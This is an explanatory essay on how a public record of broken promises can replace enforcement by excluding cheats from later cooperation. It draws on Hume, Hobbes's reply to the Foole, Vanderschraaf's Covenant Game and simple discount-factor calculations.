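# Reputation as a substitute for enforcement: how a record of broken commitments excludes an agent from later cooperation

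## What does it mean for a record to replace enforcement?

People, firms and states often make agreements that nobody can force them to keep. They may keep them anyway, because a party that breaks its word gains once, and others who hear of it may then refuse to deal with it again. This mechanism, usually called reputation, combines a record of what an agent (a person, a firm or any other party that makes choices) did in the past with the refusal of others to deal with an agent whose record is bad. Philosophers have discussed it for centuries, and game theorists later identified conditions under which it works.

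A standard example comes from *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours grow corn. One crop is ripe today, the other will be ripe tomorrow, and each farmer needs the other's help to bring the harvest in. They feel no particular kindness for each other, and there is no court to enforce a promise. Suppose they promise to help each other, and the farmer with the late crop spends today in her neighbour's field. By tomorrow morning his corn is in the barn, and helping her would take a day of hard labour and gain him nothing. She can foresee this, so she does not help him in the first place, and both lose their harvests.

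In Hume's own version, the farmers make no promise. He introduces promises afterwards, as part of his solution. Someone who promises, he writes, accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. In Hume's view, a promise gives the speaker a new motive because other people will treat a failure as a reason to refuse him later, and the words have no force of their own. Thomas Hobbes had given a similar warning in *Leviathan* (1651).

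### Three responses to a broken promise

Suppose the late farmer did help and her neighbour then stayed at home. He has committed a breach, because he failed to perform after she had. It would also be a breach if she had not yet performed but he had good reason to expect that she would. Three things might happen to him next.

A magistrate might fine him or send men to make him work. This is enforcement, and it requires a third party with power over him. The late farmer might retaliate herself by taking some of his corn, or by accepting his help next year and then not helping him in return. How much he has to fear from retaliation depends on her strength and on whether the two will meet again. The other farmers of the district, who lost nothing by what he did, might refuse to exchange labour with him. This is exclusion, which some writers call ostracism or boycott. He loses the benefit of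 their help, but nobody takes his corn or uses force against him.

The victim of a broken agreement can refuse to deal again with the person who broke it, but her refusal alone deprives him of only one partner among many. Most of his loss has to come from people who had no part in the agreement. A record matters because these people, unlike the victim, would not otherwise know what he did.

A court can order the early farmer to pay for the day's work he owes, but excluding him from later cooperation does not by itself compensate the woman he cheated. Exclusion protects his later partners, and the prospect of it may deter cheating. A record therefore replaces enforcement only in the sense that it gives an agent sufficient reason to keep its commitments even though nobody could force it to.

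Both enforcement and reputation can involve a judge. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007) describes Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of merchant trade in fourteenth-century Europe. In the model, a trader who claims to have been cheated at a fair pays a judge for a ruling, and a merchant found guilty must either make restitution or in effect lose the right to trade there. Here exclusion does obtain compensation for the victim, though indirectly. Vanderschraaf points out that in models of this kind the threat of shunning makes merchants comply, so the judge needs no coercive power. Game theorists, including Vanderschraaf, often call a boycott a "punishment", so readers of that literature have to check each time which of the three responses the word refers to.

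### The prisoner's dilemma, and the option to stay out

The farmers' problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives an example that is closer to trade than the familiar story about prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap leaves each with 3, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, he has 4 and she has 0. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off by 1 if he keeps his cap, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps.

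That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but need not be good for anyone. This one is the game's only equilibrium, and both players would prefer a different outcome.

Parties can usually decline to enter a real agreement, but the prisoner's dilemma leaves out this option. Vanderschraaf adds it in his Covenant Game, named after Hobbes's word for a commitment of this kind. Each party may perform, double-cross or boycott (decline to enter the agreement). The table shows the payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

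| | Performs | Double-crosses | Boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performs** | 1, 1 | −l, 1+g | 0, 0 |
| **Double-crosses** | 1+g, −l | −c, −c | 0, 0 |
| **Boycotts** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Mutual performance is worth 1 to each party, and working alone is worth 0. The extra gain from cheating a partner who performs is g, that partner's loss is l, and c is what each loses when both cheat. Vanderschraaf requires that g be positive and that l be greater than c, so that being the only one to perform is the worst result. The loss c can be zero, as with the caps, where two broken promises leave Bill and Rose where they started. It is above zero when entering an agreement uses something up, such as time or the chance of another partner. The table simplifies the farmers' case by treating the two choices as simultaneous, when in fact the early farmer knows what his neighbour did before he decides.

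If the parties meet only once, the new option does not produce cooperation. Double-crossing does at least as well as performing against every choice the other party can make, and better against two of them, so neither party can expect the other to perform. When c is above zero, entering an agreement in which both will cheat is worse than staying out. Vanderschraaf concludes that mutual boycott is then the only equilibrium. There are others, because a party that faces a certain boycott gets 0 whatever it chooses, but no exchange takes place in any of them, so both farmers still lose their harvests.

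### Why the option to refuse matters

The option to refuse changes the position of someone who meets a known cheat. In some simulations, Vanderschraaf sets g and c at 1 and l at 2. With those numbers, a party that performs with a double-crosser loses 2, a party that double-crosses in return loses 1, and a party that refuses loses nothing. Refusal therefore protects the refuser, whatever its effect on the defector (an agent that has committed a breach). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rational player in an optional game of this kind engages if and only if she expects the other to cooperate.

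The second advantage concerns what observers can infer. Suppose a neighbour sees one farmer leave another's corn unharvested. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, this may be a breach or a response to the second farmer's earlier treatment of somebody else, because the only way to act against a defector is to defect in turn. To tell which, the neighbour must know the second farmer's history, which raises the same question about still earlier partners. Two parties who deal only with each other avoid this problem because each remembers what the other did. In a community where partners change, an observer who mistakes a justified response for a breach will defect against an innocent party, and will then look like a cheat to the next observer.

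The Covenant Game avoids most of this. Agents act against a defector by boycotting it, so a double-cross is always a breach and nobody can mistake a boycott for one. It can still be unclear whether the boycotted agent deserved it. In the main strategy that Vanderschraaf analyses, an agent that refuses an innocent counterpart loses its own innocence, so observers must know something about both parties to apply the rule. He also mentions a variant in which refusing the innocent is no offence, which gives similar results.

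In models with no separate move for refusal, an agent can refuse to help a defector only by defecting itself. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes the problem this creates under image scoring, a rule that raises an agent's reputation for past cooperation and lowers it for past defection. An agent that withholds help from a defector damages its own reputation under this rule.

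Being able to refuse an interaction can help people even when they don't know whom to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researchers Orbell and Dawes compared people playing an optional prisoner's dilemma with people playing the ordinary one, and average payoffs were higher with the option. People who intended to cooperate did better when they could stay out, and people who intended to defect generally did worse. The participants had not worked out who was reliable. They seem to have expected others to act as they themselves would, so cooperators entered and defectors stayed out.

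That is a sorting effect, and it needs no record. It may also be fragile. In the evolutionary models of *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games (2022)*, optional games that players meet only once yield little cooperation, and cooperation looks more promising when players opt out depending on what others did before. The two results need not conflict, because the experiment measures how people choose in a single game, while the models track which strategies spread over time. Both are consistent with the view that the option to leave protects people, but deters would-be defectors only when refusal depends on past conduct.

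### Record, reputation and good standing

An agent can fail to perform without committing a breach. If the late farmer has good reason to think that her neighbour will stay at home tomorrow, she may keep out of his field today, even if she had said she would come. Hobbes and Hume both accept this. Vanderschraaf, following Gregory Kavka, calls this a defensive violation and a breach an offensive one. We can call the defensive kind justified refusal, a term that also covers the more common case in which an agent declines to make an agreement because it cannot expect the other party to perform.

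A record is the information about an agent's past conduct that a prospective partner can see. It may be a ledger, a rating or what the neighbours say, and it may be incomplete or false. Reputation is what others expect of the agent because of that record. The same record can easily lead to different reputations, since two farmers may hear the same story about a third and draw different conclusions from it. Such differences cannot arise in Vanderschraaf's formal results, because each agent carries a marker that everyone can read, with the value 1 for innocent or 0 for guilty.

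Outside that idealised setting, a reputation is closer to a probability. Let p be how likely a possible partner thinks the agent is to perform. A partner who intends to perform can expect p − (1 − p)l from an agreement and 0 from refusing, so entering is worthwhile when p is greater than l/(1 + l). If l is 2, the agent must seem more than two-thirds likely to perform. If the partner has more to lose and l is 9, the agent must seem more than nine-tenths likely to. An agent is in good standing when its record is good enough for others to deal with it, and the calculation suggests that the same record may be good enough for a day's harvesting but not for a loan.

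### What exclusion needs

For the early farmer to lose by staying at home, four conditions have to hold.

1. He has future dealings worth having.
2. His prospective partners learn of the breach.
3. Those who learn of it refuse him.
4. He remains identifiable as the man who committed it.

The first condition depends partly on how much he cares about later harvests. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, the same payoff the year after counts as 0.81, and an endless series of them starting next year counts as 9. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. A farmer who is about to sell his land has a low δ in either case, so the threat of exclusion means little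 to him. It also means little to a farmer who can harvest his corn almost as well alone as with help. Whether the threat is large enough to deter also depends on g.

The late farmer will remember what happened, but the others in the district did not see it and have only her word against his. Even those who believe her may not act on it, because the early farmer may offer unusually good terms and turning him down means giving up a deal that might have gone well. These failures compound. If half of his possible partners hear of the breach and half of those refuse him, three out of four will still work with him.

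The fourth condition is that others can connect the agent with its record, since otherwise the record can't exclude it. This is easy to overlook because in a village it holds without anyone's effort. A record attaches to a name, a face or an account, so a defector that returns as an apparent stranger will find partners who would have refused it had they known. Passing as a stranger is hard for a farmer whom the whole district knows by sight, but much easier for a trader who deals by letter under a name he chose himself.

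## Why did Hobbes say a promise-breaker is admitted only by others' error?

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the prospect of exclusion is reason enough to keep a promise. He is defending his third law of nature, which requires people to perform their covenants. A covenant is an exchange in which at least one party commits to perform later. For Hobbes, a law of nature is a rule of reason that forbids people to do what would destroy them. He therefore has to show that people who break their covenants put themselves in danger, rather than that promise-breaking is wicked.

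### The Foole's question

Hobbes gives the opposing case to a character he calls the Foole, after the fool in the Psalms who denies God in his heart. The Foole says there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that covenants exist, that people sometimes break them, and that others may call a breach unjust, but he asks whether a breach might still sometimes be reasonable. He argues that each person has to look after his own preservation, so each may keep or break a covenant, whichever serves him better.

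Hobbes considers an heir who kills his father and takes the crown. He also cites a rule of English law by which an heir's conviction for treason lapses the moment he inherits the throne. In both cases the wrongdoer ends up beyond the reach of the people who might have punished him or refused to cooperate with him. A king doesn't depend on his neighbours' help as a farmer does at harvest. These are hard cases for any argument from exclusion, because the wrongdoer gains enough from the breach to make up for losing everyone's trust.

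Hobbes holds that promises are void if neither party has any security that the other will perform, so neither breaks them by failing to perform. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other party has already performed, or when some power will make him perform. Hume's early farmer is in that position once his neighbour has helped him bring in his corn.

The late farmer predicts how the other farmer will answer the Foole's question, so she never helps him. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) describes her reasoning as backward induction, or solving a game from its last move to its first. If others can see how a Foole reasons, he never gets the help he hoped to exploit. He can profit only if others think better of him than he deserves.

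### The reply

Hobbes first argues that a choice should be judged by what the person could foresee when making it. A man may do something that, as far as anyone can foresee, tends to his own destruction, and then benefit by accident, but Hobbes writes that "such events do not make it reasonably or wisely done". Someone who drinks from a well after a credible warning that it is poisoned has chosen badly, even if the warning turns out to be false. By this standard, whether breaking a promise is reasonable depends on what the promise-breaker could expect when he decided.

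Hobbes then argues that where no common power keeps people in awe, everyone is everyone else's enemy, and nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit alone. Each person needs confederates, who join expecting that all will defend one another. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him gives them no reason to expect this, so he can count only on his own power.

Hobbes says that someone who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may reasonably do so. No society that unites for peace and defence can then receive him "but by the errour of them that receive him". Admitting him is an error because the members need allies they can rely on for defence, and he has shown that he will defend them only while it suits him. If they keep him, they have failed to see the danger.

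Hobbes allows that people can make this error and let a promise-breaker go on living in society. Such a man owes his life to mistakes that he "could not foresee, nor reckon upon", because he perishes if the others cast him out. In terms of probability, Hobbes claims that the chance of such errors is too small to stake one's life on. A breach that turns out well was therefore still a bad bet, so a prosperous cheat does not refute him.

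Hobbes judges the usurper by the same standard. A rebel may win the crown, but he could not reasonably have expected to, and others will learn from his success to take it from him in the same way. The second argument is stronger, because it means that even a king is not beyond other people's power. The first is a generalisation about rebellions, and an heir with good evidence that his own plot would succeed could reject it.

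Two other remarks in the chapter bear on who deserves exclusion. Hobbes writes that a righteous man does not lose that title through a few unjust actions caused by sudden passion or mistake. On this view, a breach matters as evidence of the principle a person acts on, and a lapse is weaker evidence than a calculated fraud. Hobbes also denies that people may break faith with those who break faith with others. He argues that if a man's fault is enough to release you from a covenant with him, it should have been enough to stop you from making it. In the terms of the Covenant Game, he recommends refusing to make an agreement with a known cheat (the boycott) and forbids making one and then breaking it (the double-cross).

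Hume's penalty of never being trusted again is milder than Hobbes's. Hume's promise-breaker loses the exchange of services with his neighbours but survives. Hobbes can treat almost any gain from cheating as too small because nothing compensates a man for his life, but anyone who relies on Hume's version has to compare the gain with the value of the lost dealings. Hume's version still applies to far more of ordinary life, because few people who cheat on a bargain depend on their neighbours for bare survival.

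### A breach that nobody hears about

The weakest word in Hobbes's reply is "consequently", because a man who breaks a covenant in secret declares nothing. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the argument needs the false assumption that breaking a rule amounts to announcing publicly that one breaks it. This is a fault in the logic however vigilant a particular society may be, since a breach and a declaration are different things.

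Kinch Hoekstra proposed a reading that avoids the fault. According to Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, Hoekstra distinguishes a Silent Foole, who denies justice only in his heart, from an Explicit Foole, who denies it aloud. He adds a Flagrant Foole, whose breaches are so blatant that they amount to a declaration. If Hobbes is answering only people who declare themselves, by speech or by flagrant conduct, the inference holds. But the conclusion then covers few people, since a sensible cheat keeps quiet. Peter Hayes objected that the silent fool is the only one worth arguing against, according to Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*.

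Springborg objects to Hoekstra that Hobbes first mentions the fool who speaks in his heart, and only afterwards adds that he sometimes speaks with his tongue too. She argues from the Latin version of *Leviathan* that Hobbes meant an *insipiens*, a madman, and had in mind the rebel or tyrant who ruins himself and his people. That reading would fit the stolen crowns in the Foole's examples, but it is less helpful for understanding a trader who quietly keeps a deposit.

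Robson prefers the terms overt and covert, and thinks a defender of Hobbes should concentrate on the covert Foole, because any reason against breaking covenants secretly is an even stronger reason against breaking them openly. He also distinguishes Fooles with a long future from those without one. He grants that cheating looks reasonable for a man who expects to live only three more months, can hide a fraud for that long, and wants the money for something that matters to him at the end of his life.

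Whether a covert Foole with a long life ahead should keep his promises depends on the odds of getting caught. Robson quotes Gregory Kavka's version of the objection, that right reason favours the breach if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain large enough. Hobbes's argument can meet this only with the extra premise that breaches are discovered often enough to make them not worth the risk. That premise is a factual claim, and Hobbes offers no evidence on how often cheats get caught.

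A policy of cheating is riskier than a single fraud. If each breach has an independent 2 per cent chance of coming to light, a man who commits fifty has about a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. But he also collects the gains as he goes, and if the first breach was worth the risk, so is a later one on the same terms. Robson adds that early breaches bring heavy guilt, which then wears off, so that the Foole breaks many more covenants and greatly increases his risk of detection. Plausibly, a man who no longer feels guilty may start to take bad risks, but guilt doesn't depend on anyone refusing to cooperate with him. It can deter a man even when nobody would ever discover his breaches, provided he is able to feel it.

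### Single acts, rules and dispositions

Some defenders of Hobbes change what he recommends. The course notes *Philosophy 433* describe two readings. On the first, a person should do whatever has the greatest expected benefit for him, given what he has reason to believe, and Hobbes holds that breaking a promise never does. The second is Kavka's, which the notes call rule-egoist. A rule-egoist judges general rules by how well they serve him over time and follows the best ones, even when following one in a particular case leaves him worse off.

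Kavka's reading makes Hobbes easier to defend, because people tempted to cheat probably tend to overrate their chances of getting away with it, and a firm rule protects them from that mistake. The reading is less convincing against a Foole who judges his chances well. If he can see that breaking a particular covenant would serve him better than keeping the rule, he will not be persuaded by hearing that the rule is usually best.

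David Gauthier thinks that the Foole's argument succeeds as long as Hobbes judges the rationality of each performance by its own benefit. Zenzinger explains in *The Resurgence of the Foole* that, in Gauthier's view, Hobbes needs to say that performing is rational whenever it benefits a person to be *disposed* to perform. Gauthier's constrained maximiser has this disposition and cooperates only with others of the same kind. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, only constrained maximisers find partners, so the disposition benefits them.

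Zenzinger takes the main difficulty from a critic named Campbell. If people can change their dispositions, a constrained maximiser would gain by dropping hers and cheating her partner once he has performed. Her partner can foresee this, so he doesn't perform, and they fail to cooperate, like Hume's farmers. To prevent this, Gauthier needs agents who give up the ability to change their dispositions. Lovett also turns to self-binding in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*. Hobbes's reply seems wrong to him as a claim about what is prudent in every case, but he thinks it makes sense as an incompletely worked-out claim about the prudence of binding oneself.

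An agent with a visible record has less need to bind itself, because it has a reason not to cheat even when it is free to. The dispositional replies are most useful when a breach would not show up in the record, but they are demanding in those cases, because the agent must keep its promise without a reputation at stake.

Commentators still disagree about Hobbes's answer. In *Hobbes' Reply to the fool*, Gilboa (2000) criticises both Kavka's and Jean Hampton's reconstructions but concludes that Hobbes was right to call covenant-keeping rational. *Reason and Justice* (2023) observes that commentators find his answer surprisingly vague. It attributes the vagueness to a tension Hobbes never resolved between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable, roughly the difference between pursuing one's own ends well and accepting fair terms with others.

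### If the reply works, why have a sovereign?

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* to show that people need a sovereign. Just before he introduces the Foole, he says that justice cannot exist until there is a "coercive Power, to compell men equally to the performance of their Covenants". In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf credits Hampton and Kavka with pointing out the problem that if the fear of exclusion already gives everyone sufficient reason to keep covenants, nobody needs a government to enforce them.

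This objection questions whether Hobbes can accept his reply to the Foole and keep his politics. It doesn't refute the reply itself, so a reader who doesn't share his politics can accept the reply and drop the sovereign. Gauthier leans that way, arguing that a sovereign is burdensome and that people would do better if they could keep agreements without one. Zenzinger answers on Hobbes's behalf that this is a reason to reject the sovereign only if people really could have kept agreements without one.

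Hampton's reconstruction explains how reputation could fail as a substitute for enforcement. On her account, people without a government face an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation may well be rational, but they are too short-sighted to give enough weight to the long-term benefits. They therefore break covenants they would have benefited from keeping. A sovereign could then help by attaching an immediate penalty to a breach, which even a short-sighted person would notice.

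*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) disputes this diagnosis. Some people may misjudge their situation, but far-sighted people would hold back too, because they can't be sure of one another. In an assurance game, each player does best to cooperate if the other does, and to hold back if the other holds back. With the article's numbers, cooperating yields 4 if the other player cooperates and −2 if not, while holding back yields 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if not. A player should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A sovereign might give her that confidence, which foresight does not.

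The article also makes the sovereign responsible for exclusion. The sovereign must always punish the Foole and may expel or execute her, but need not catch every offender. If free riding is worth 6 to a Foole who escapes and −2 to one who is caught, a three-eighths chance of detection lowers its expected value to 3, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation. On this reading, Hobbes's reply is about enforcement and has little to do with records. However, Hobbes's text gives some support to the older reading, because the argument about confederates explicitly describes a condition of war, with no common power, where only a promise-breaker's possible allies could exclude him.

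Perhaps Hobbes can hold both that exclusion deters promise-breaking and that people need a sovereign. Exclusion might hold together a small confederacy whose members know one another but fail in a whole country, where most people deal with strangers. Hobbes doesn't say this, and it would make his case for the sovereign depend on how far news of broken promises travels.

### The Foole with a ring

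A Foole whom nobody could ever connect with his breaches would be much harder to answer. Vanderschraaf bases such a Foole on a story in Plato's *Republic*, in which a Lydian shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole has this ring and can also make himself look like somebody else. He makes a covenant disguised as another man, takes the benefit and disappears when it is his turn to perform. The others then punish the man he impersonated. Vanderschraaf notes that a masked robber or a buyer with a stolen credit card number comes fairly close to this.

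Hobbes's argument about error fails against the Invisible Foole. The people who admit him are mistaken about him, but he can count on their mistake because he causes it.

Vanderschraaf offers two replies. The first is that concealment may not last, because a ring can be lost. Suppose people forgive an ordinary defector who makes amends, but never again keep agreements with anyone they catch cheating with a ring. If the chance of discovery in each period is high enough, and people care enough about the future, they can expect to do worse by using the ring than by not using it.

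The other reply works even if the ring never fails. It assumes that each victim of a breach may lose patience and permanently stop performing for anybody. If the chance of that is one in ten, after twenty victims there is only a 12 per cent chance that all are still willing to perform. Those who have given up disappoint their own partners, some of whom give up in turn, and eventually the Foole has nobody left to exploit. Vanderschraaf calls this indirect punishment. Unlike exclusion, it does not require anybody to know who committed the breach, and it harms the innocent as well as the guilty.

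Vanderschraaf refers to his own unpublished manuscript for the proofs of both results, and he considers both replies inconclusive. The Invisible Foole has no prior reason to think that the people he meets will be so unforgiving. Stories of powerful cheats who later fell, such as the Athenians after they mistreated the Melians, are weak evidence that people are this unforgiving. The appeal to discovery also weakens the original challenge, which assumed perfect concealment. The reply based on indirect punishment keeps that assumption, but a Foole who rarely cheats in a large community might reasonably expect its trust to last beyond his lifetime. These are factual disagreements about how well people can hide their cheating and how their victims react.

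### A community of Fooles

Hobbes assumes that the Foole's neighbours keep agreements only with people who keep theirs. If most of the neighbours are Fooles themselves, they will not keep agreements with him whatever he does, so he gains nothing from a good record. Vanderschraaf observes that if one of them happens to keep an agreement, the Foole may as well take advantage of it. Hobbes's reply fails equally if the neighbours are so trusting that they keep agreements with everyone, regardless of record, because the Foole can then exploit them for as long as he likes. Until somebody cheats, he may be unable to tell such people from a community that would cast him out.

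Brian Skyrms concluded from this that the game theory of repeated dealings shows that keeping covenants *can* be rational, but not that it *must* be, as Hobbes wanted to show. Vanderschraaf develops this point. Keeping covenants is the best response to neighbours who exclude cheats and whom one expects to go on meeting. But the same repeated game has many equilibria. In one, nobody keeps covenants, and in others some people exploit the rest part of the time and do better than they would if everyone kept faith. The Foole cannot tell by reason alone which of these his neighbours are following, so he has to find out how they treat people who cheat.

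Kavka and Skyrms also developed an argument that would defeat Hobbes's reply even among neighbours who would like to exclude cheats. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will live to have more than a million opportunities to cooperate, and knows that everyone else knows it. At the last opportunity there is no later cooperation to lose, so nobody performs. What people do at the one before can't change that, so nobody performs then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier opportunity. The argument seriously challenges the logic of Hobbes's reply if its assumptions hold, but it needs common knowledge of the limit and of everyone's rationality, which actual communities may well lack. Vanderschraaf adds that people can also have too little common knowledge for Hobbes's reply to work, because they can't exclude promise-breakers they can't identify.

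## When is the threat of exclusion enough to keep a promise?

Even if the early farmer's neighbours refuse to deal with cheats, he has to decide whether saving a day's work now is worth more to him than the help he would lose later. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes this comparison for two parties with no outside judge. Each weighs what it would gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose if the other detected the violation and ended the agreement. The comparison is the same when a whole community refuses to deal with the violator, but he has more to lose.

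### Weighing one breach

In the Covenant Game, if a farmer's partner performs, he gets 1 if he performs too and 1 + g if he double-crosses her. Double-crossing her therefore gains him an extra g immediately.

The loss comes later and takes a few steps to work out. Let x be the chance that he has a dealing in any later round. Each dealing is worth 1 to him while he is in good standing. If the others exclude him, he falls back on whatever he can do alone, which earns him u for each dealing he misses. Exclusion therefore costs him x(1 − u) in an average round. He discounts a loss in the next round by δ, one in the round after by δ², and so on, and the series δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). He suffers the loss only if the breach becomes known to all, which has probability q. He does at least as well by performing if

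q·x·(1 − u)·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the same condition as a threshold:

δ ≥ g / (g + q·x·(1 − u)).

We need to consider only a single breach, because if nobody notices it, the farmer faces the same choice at his next dealing. If he should expect to lose by breaching once, he should also expect to lose by breaching repeatedly.

The table assumes that a breach doubles what the agent gets from a dealing, so g is 1. It starts with the best case for exclusion and then weakens one condition at a time. The last column treats δ as the chance of another round, so δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of rounds still to come.

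| Situation | q | x | u | δ must be at least | Further rounds he must expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach becomes known, there is a dealing every round, and an outcast earns nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Only half of breaches become known | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| He also has a dealing in only half of the rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| An outcast also earns half as much alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 8 |

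Each of these changes halves the expected loss, so it doubles the number of future harvests the farmer must expect if he is to keep his promise. In the first row he needs to expect one more harvest on average, and in the last he needs eight. Because q, x and 1 − u are multiplied together, frequent trade can partly make up for slow news. But if any one of the three is close to zero, the other two can hardly help. For example, a farmer who can harvest almost as well alone loses little by being excluded, even if all his neighbours hear that he broke his promise.

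The formula also shows how much third parties add to the threat of exclusion. Suppose the farmer exchanges labour equally often with each of ten neighbours, and everyone always learns of a breach. If only the neighbour he cheated refuses him afterwards, he loses a tenth of his later dealings, and with g = 1 his δ must be at least 0.91 for the threat to keep him to his promise. If all ten refuse him, a δ of 0.50 is enough.

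### The Humean strategy

So far this section has assumed how the neighbours behave. In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf specifies a rule for everyone and proves that, if all follow it, nobody gains by departing from it alone. He calls it the Humean strategy because he thinks Hume stated the consequences of a breach more clearly than Hobbes did. Everyone starts out innocent, and a party that follows the rule keeps its agreements with innocent parties and boycotts guilty ones. A party becomes guilty if it fails to perform with an innocent counterpart, or if it enters an agreement with a guilty one, even if it then performs. Neither Hobbes nor Hume considered people who deal with the guilty. Vanderschraaf adds the second condition to discourage people from profiting by such deals.

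His Corollary 4 covers a community in which every breach becomes known. If an agent's chance of a dealing is the same in every round, the Humean strategy is an equilibrium when each agent's discount factor satisfies

δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g).

Proposition 5 extends this to breaches that come to light only with probability q:

δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g − x + qx).

When q = 1, the second bound reduces to the first. When q = 0, it becomes δ ≥ 1, which no agent can meet because discount factors are below 1. In both results, an outcast earns nothing, so u = 0.

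When there is a dealing in every round, Proposition 5 gives δ ≥ g/(g + q), as in the derivation above. When x is lower, Vanderschraaf's bound is stricter, as in the third row of the table, where it is 0.86 instead of 0.80. The bounds differ because he counts the promise-breaker's payoff as 1 + g, which presupposes that a dealing is under way, but counts the honest agent's payoff for the same round as only x, the average over rounds with and without a dealing. With x at 0.5 and g at 1, breaking the promise then appears to gain 1.5. But an agent deciding whether to break a promise already has a partner and would get 1 by performing, so the real gain is 1. The stricter bound is sufficient for his proof but not necessary, since an agent with a δ of 0.82 still does best to keep a promise to a partner in good standing.

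In Vanderschraaf's proof, q is the probability that an offence is broadcast to the whole community as it happens. If it is, the guilt becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone else does, and so on. If there is no broadcast, everyone goes on performing with the cheat, including the person he cheated. She knows what he did, but if she refused him on her own, a broadcast might report her as the guilty party. Real victims probably don't behave that way. The theorem depends heavily on a public source of news, and it doesn't establish whether ordinary gossip could do the same job.

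The theorem also requires that people never break the rule by mistake. Vanderschraaf points out that if every member has even a small chance of doing so in each round, everyone will eventually be boycotting everyone else. With a 1 per cent chance per round, about half the members would have broken the rule at least once after 69 rounds. Excluding offenders for a limited time avoids this, but people then need to know when each offence happened as well as who committed it.

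Large communities raise further difficulties, most of which the single number q does not capture. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) notes that classical results on repeated games often assume that players act on public information and are all rational. In a large society, Wolitzky argues, a person may see accurately what her current partner does but know little about anyone else, and at least a few people may well be irrational. Many of the classical results also assume extremely patient players, and he shows that the results change a good deal when patience isn't high relative to the size of the population.

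### Hobbes's "error" as a probability

If q is the chance that others learn of a breach and exclude the person responsible, then 1 − q is the chance that they make the error Hobbes's promise-breaker needs. We can use the formula to work out how likely that error must be for a breach to be worthwhile.

If an agent has a δ of 0.9, a dealing in every round and nothing to fall back on, his future dealings are worth 9 to him today. A breach that gains him 1 leaves him better off only if q, the chance that others notice, is below one-ninth. If the breach gains him 5, q must be below five-ninths. If it gains him 10, he is better off even if others always notice, because he loses only 9.

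In the last case, better information about breaches would not help, because q cannot rise above 1. A record cannot deter a breach that gains the agent more than all its future dealings are worth. This applies to the heir who kills for a crown, if nobody can overthrow him afterwards, and to Robson's dying man, whose future is too short to be worth protecting.

This limit is more serious than it may seem because the formula treats all dealings as equally large. A merchant might honestly deliver a hundred small orders and then receive one large payment in advance. His excellent record doesn't protect the customer if that payment is worth more to the merchant than the rest of his trade. The parties can sometimes reduce the risk by dividing the exchange, which is possible with a shipment of grain but not with a crown. In the example above, two instalments with a prize of 5 each are safe if others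 notice at least 56 per cent of breaches, whereas a single payment with a prize of 10 is never safe.

For Hobbes's outcast, who perishes, u is far below zero. If u is −99, each missed dealing leaves him 100 worse off. With δ at 0.9, the future at stake is worth 900, so breaking a promise for a prize of 10 isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery is more than one in ninety. With these numbers, Hobbes's argument holds even if people rarely catch cheats, but for Hume's farmers the frequency of detection matters a great deal.

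### A known last round

The derivation uses the same δ in every round, so the future looks the same to the farmers however long they have dealt with each other. But if everyone knows which harvest will be the last, cooperation unravels from that harvest back to the first, by Kavka and Skyrms's argument about a million opportunities.

A long future therefore doesn't help if everyone knows when it will end. With g at 1, a farmer who expects nine more harvests on average, but never knows which will be the last, should keep his promise. If he and his neighbours all know that exactly nine remain, the argument implies that he should break it, because later dealings no longer depend on what he does today. His neighbours will cheat him or refuse him at the last harvest whatever he does now, so their threat to exclude him from it gives him no reason to keep his promise.

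*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) shows that the threat of expulsion can keep a group cooperating until the final round, even though nobody cooperates in that round. In its parable, members of a tribe can hunt together or fish alone in the tribal lake. Hunting goes better with more hunters, but everyone shares the meat, so each member is tempted to let the others hunt. The tribe can drive a shirker into the wilderness, where he can neither hunt nor fish. Nobody hunts in the last round, but an expelled member is still worse off than the others because they can fish and he can't. The others lose nothing by his absence, since the catch per person doesn't depend on how many people fish, so they are willing to carry out the threat. The threat works only if a member loses more by being expelled than by hunting, and if members don't discount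 the future too heavily.

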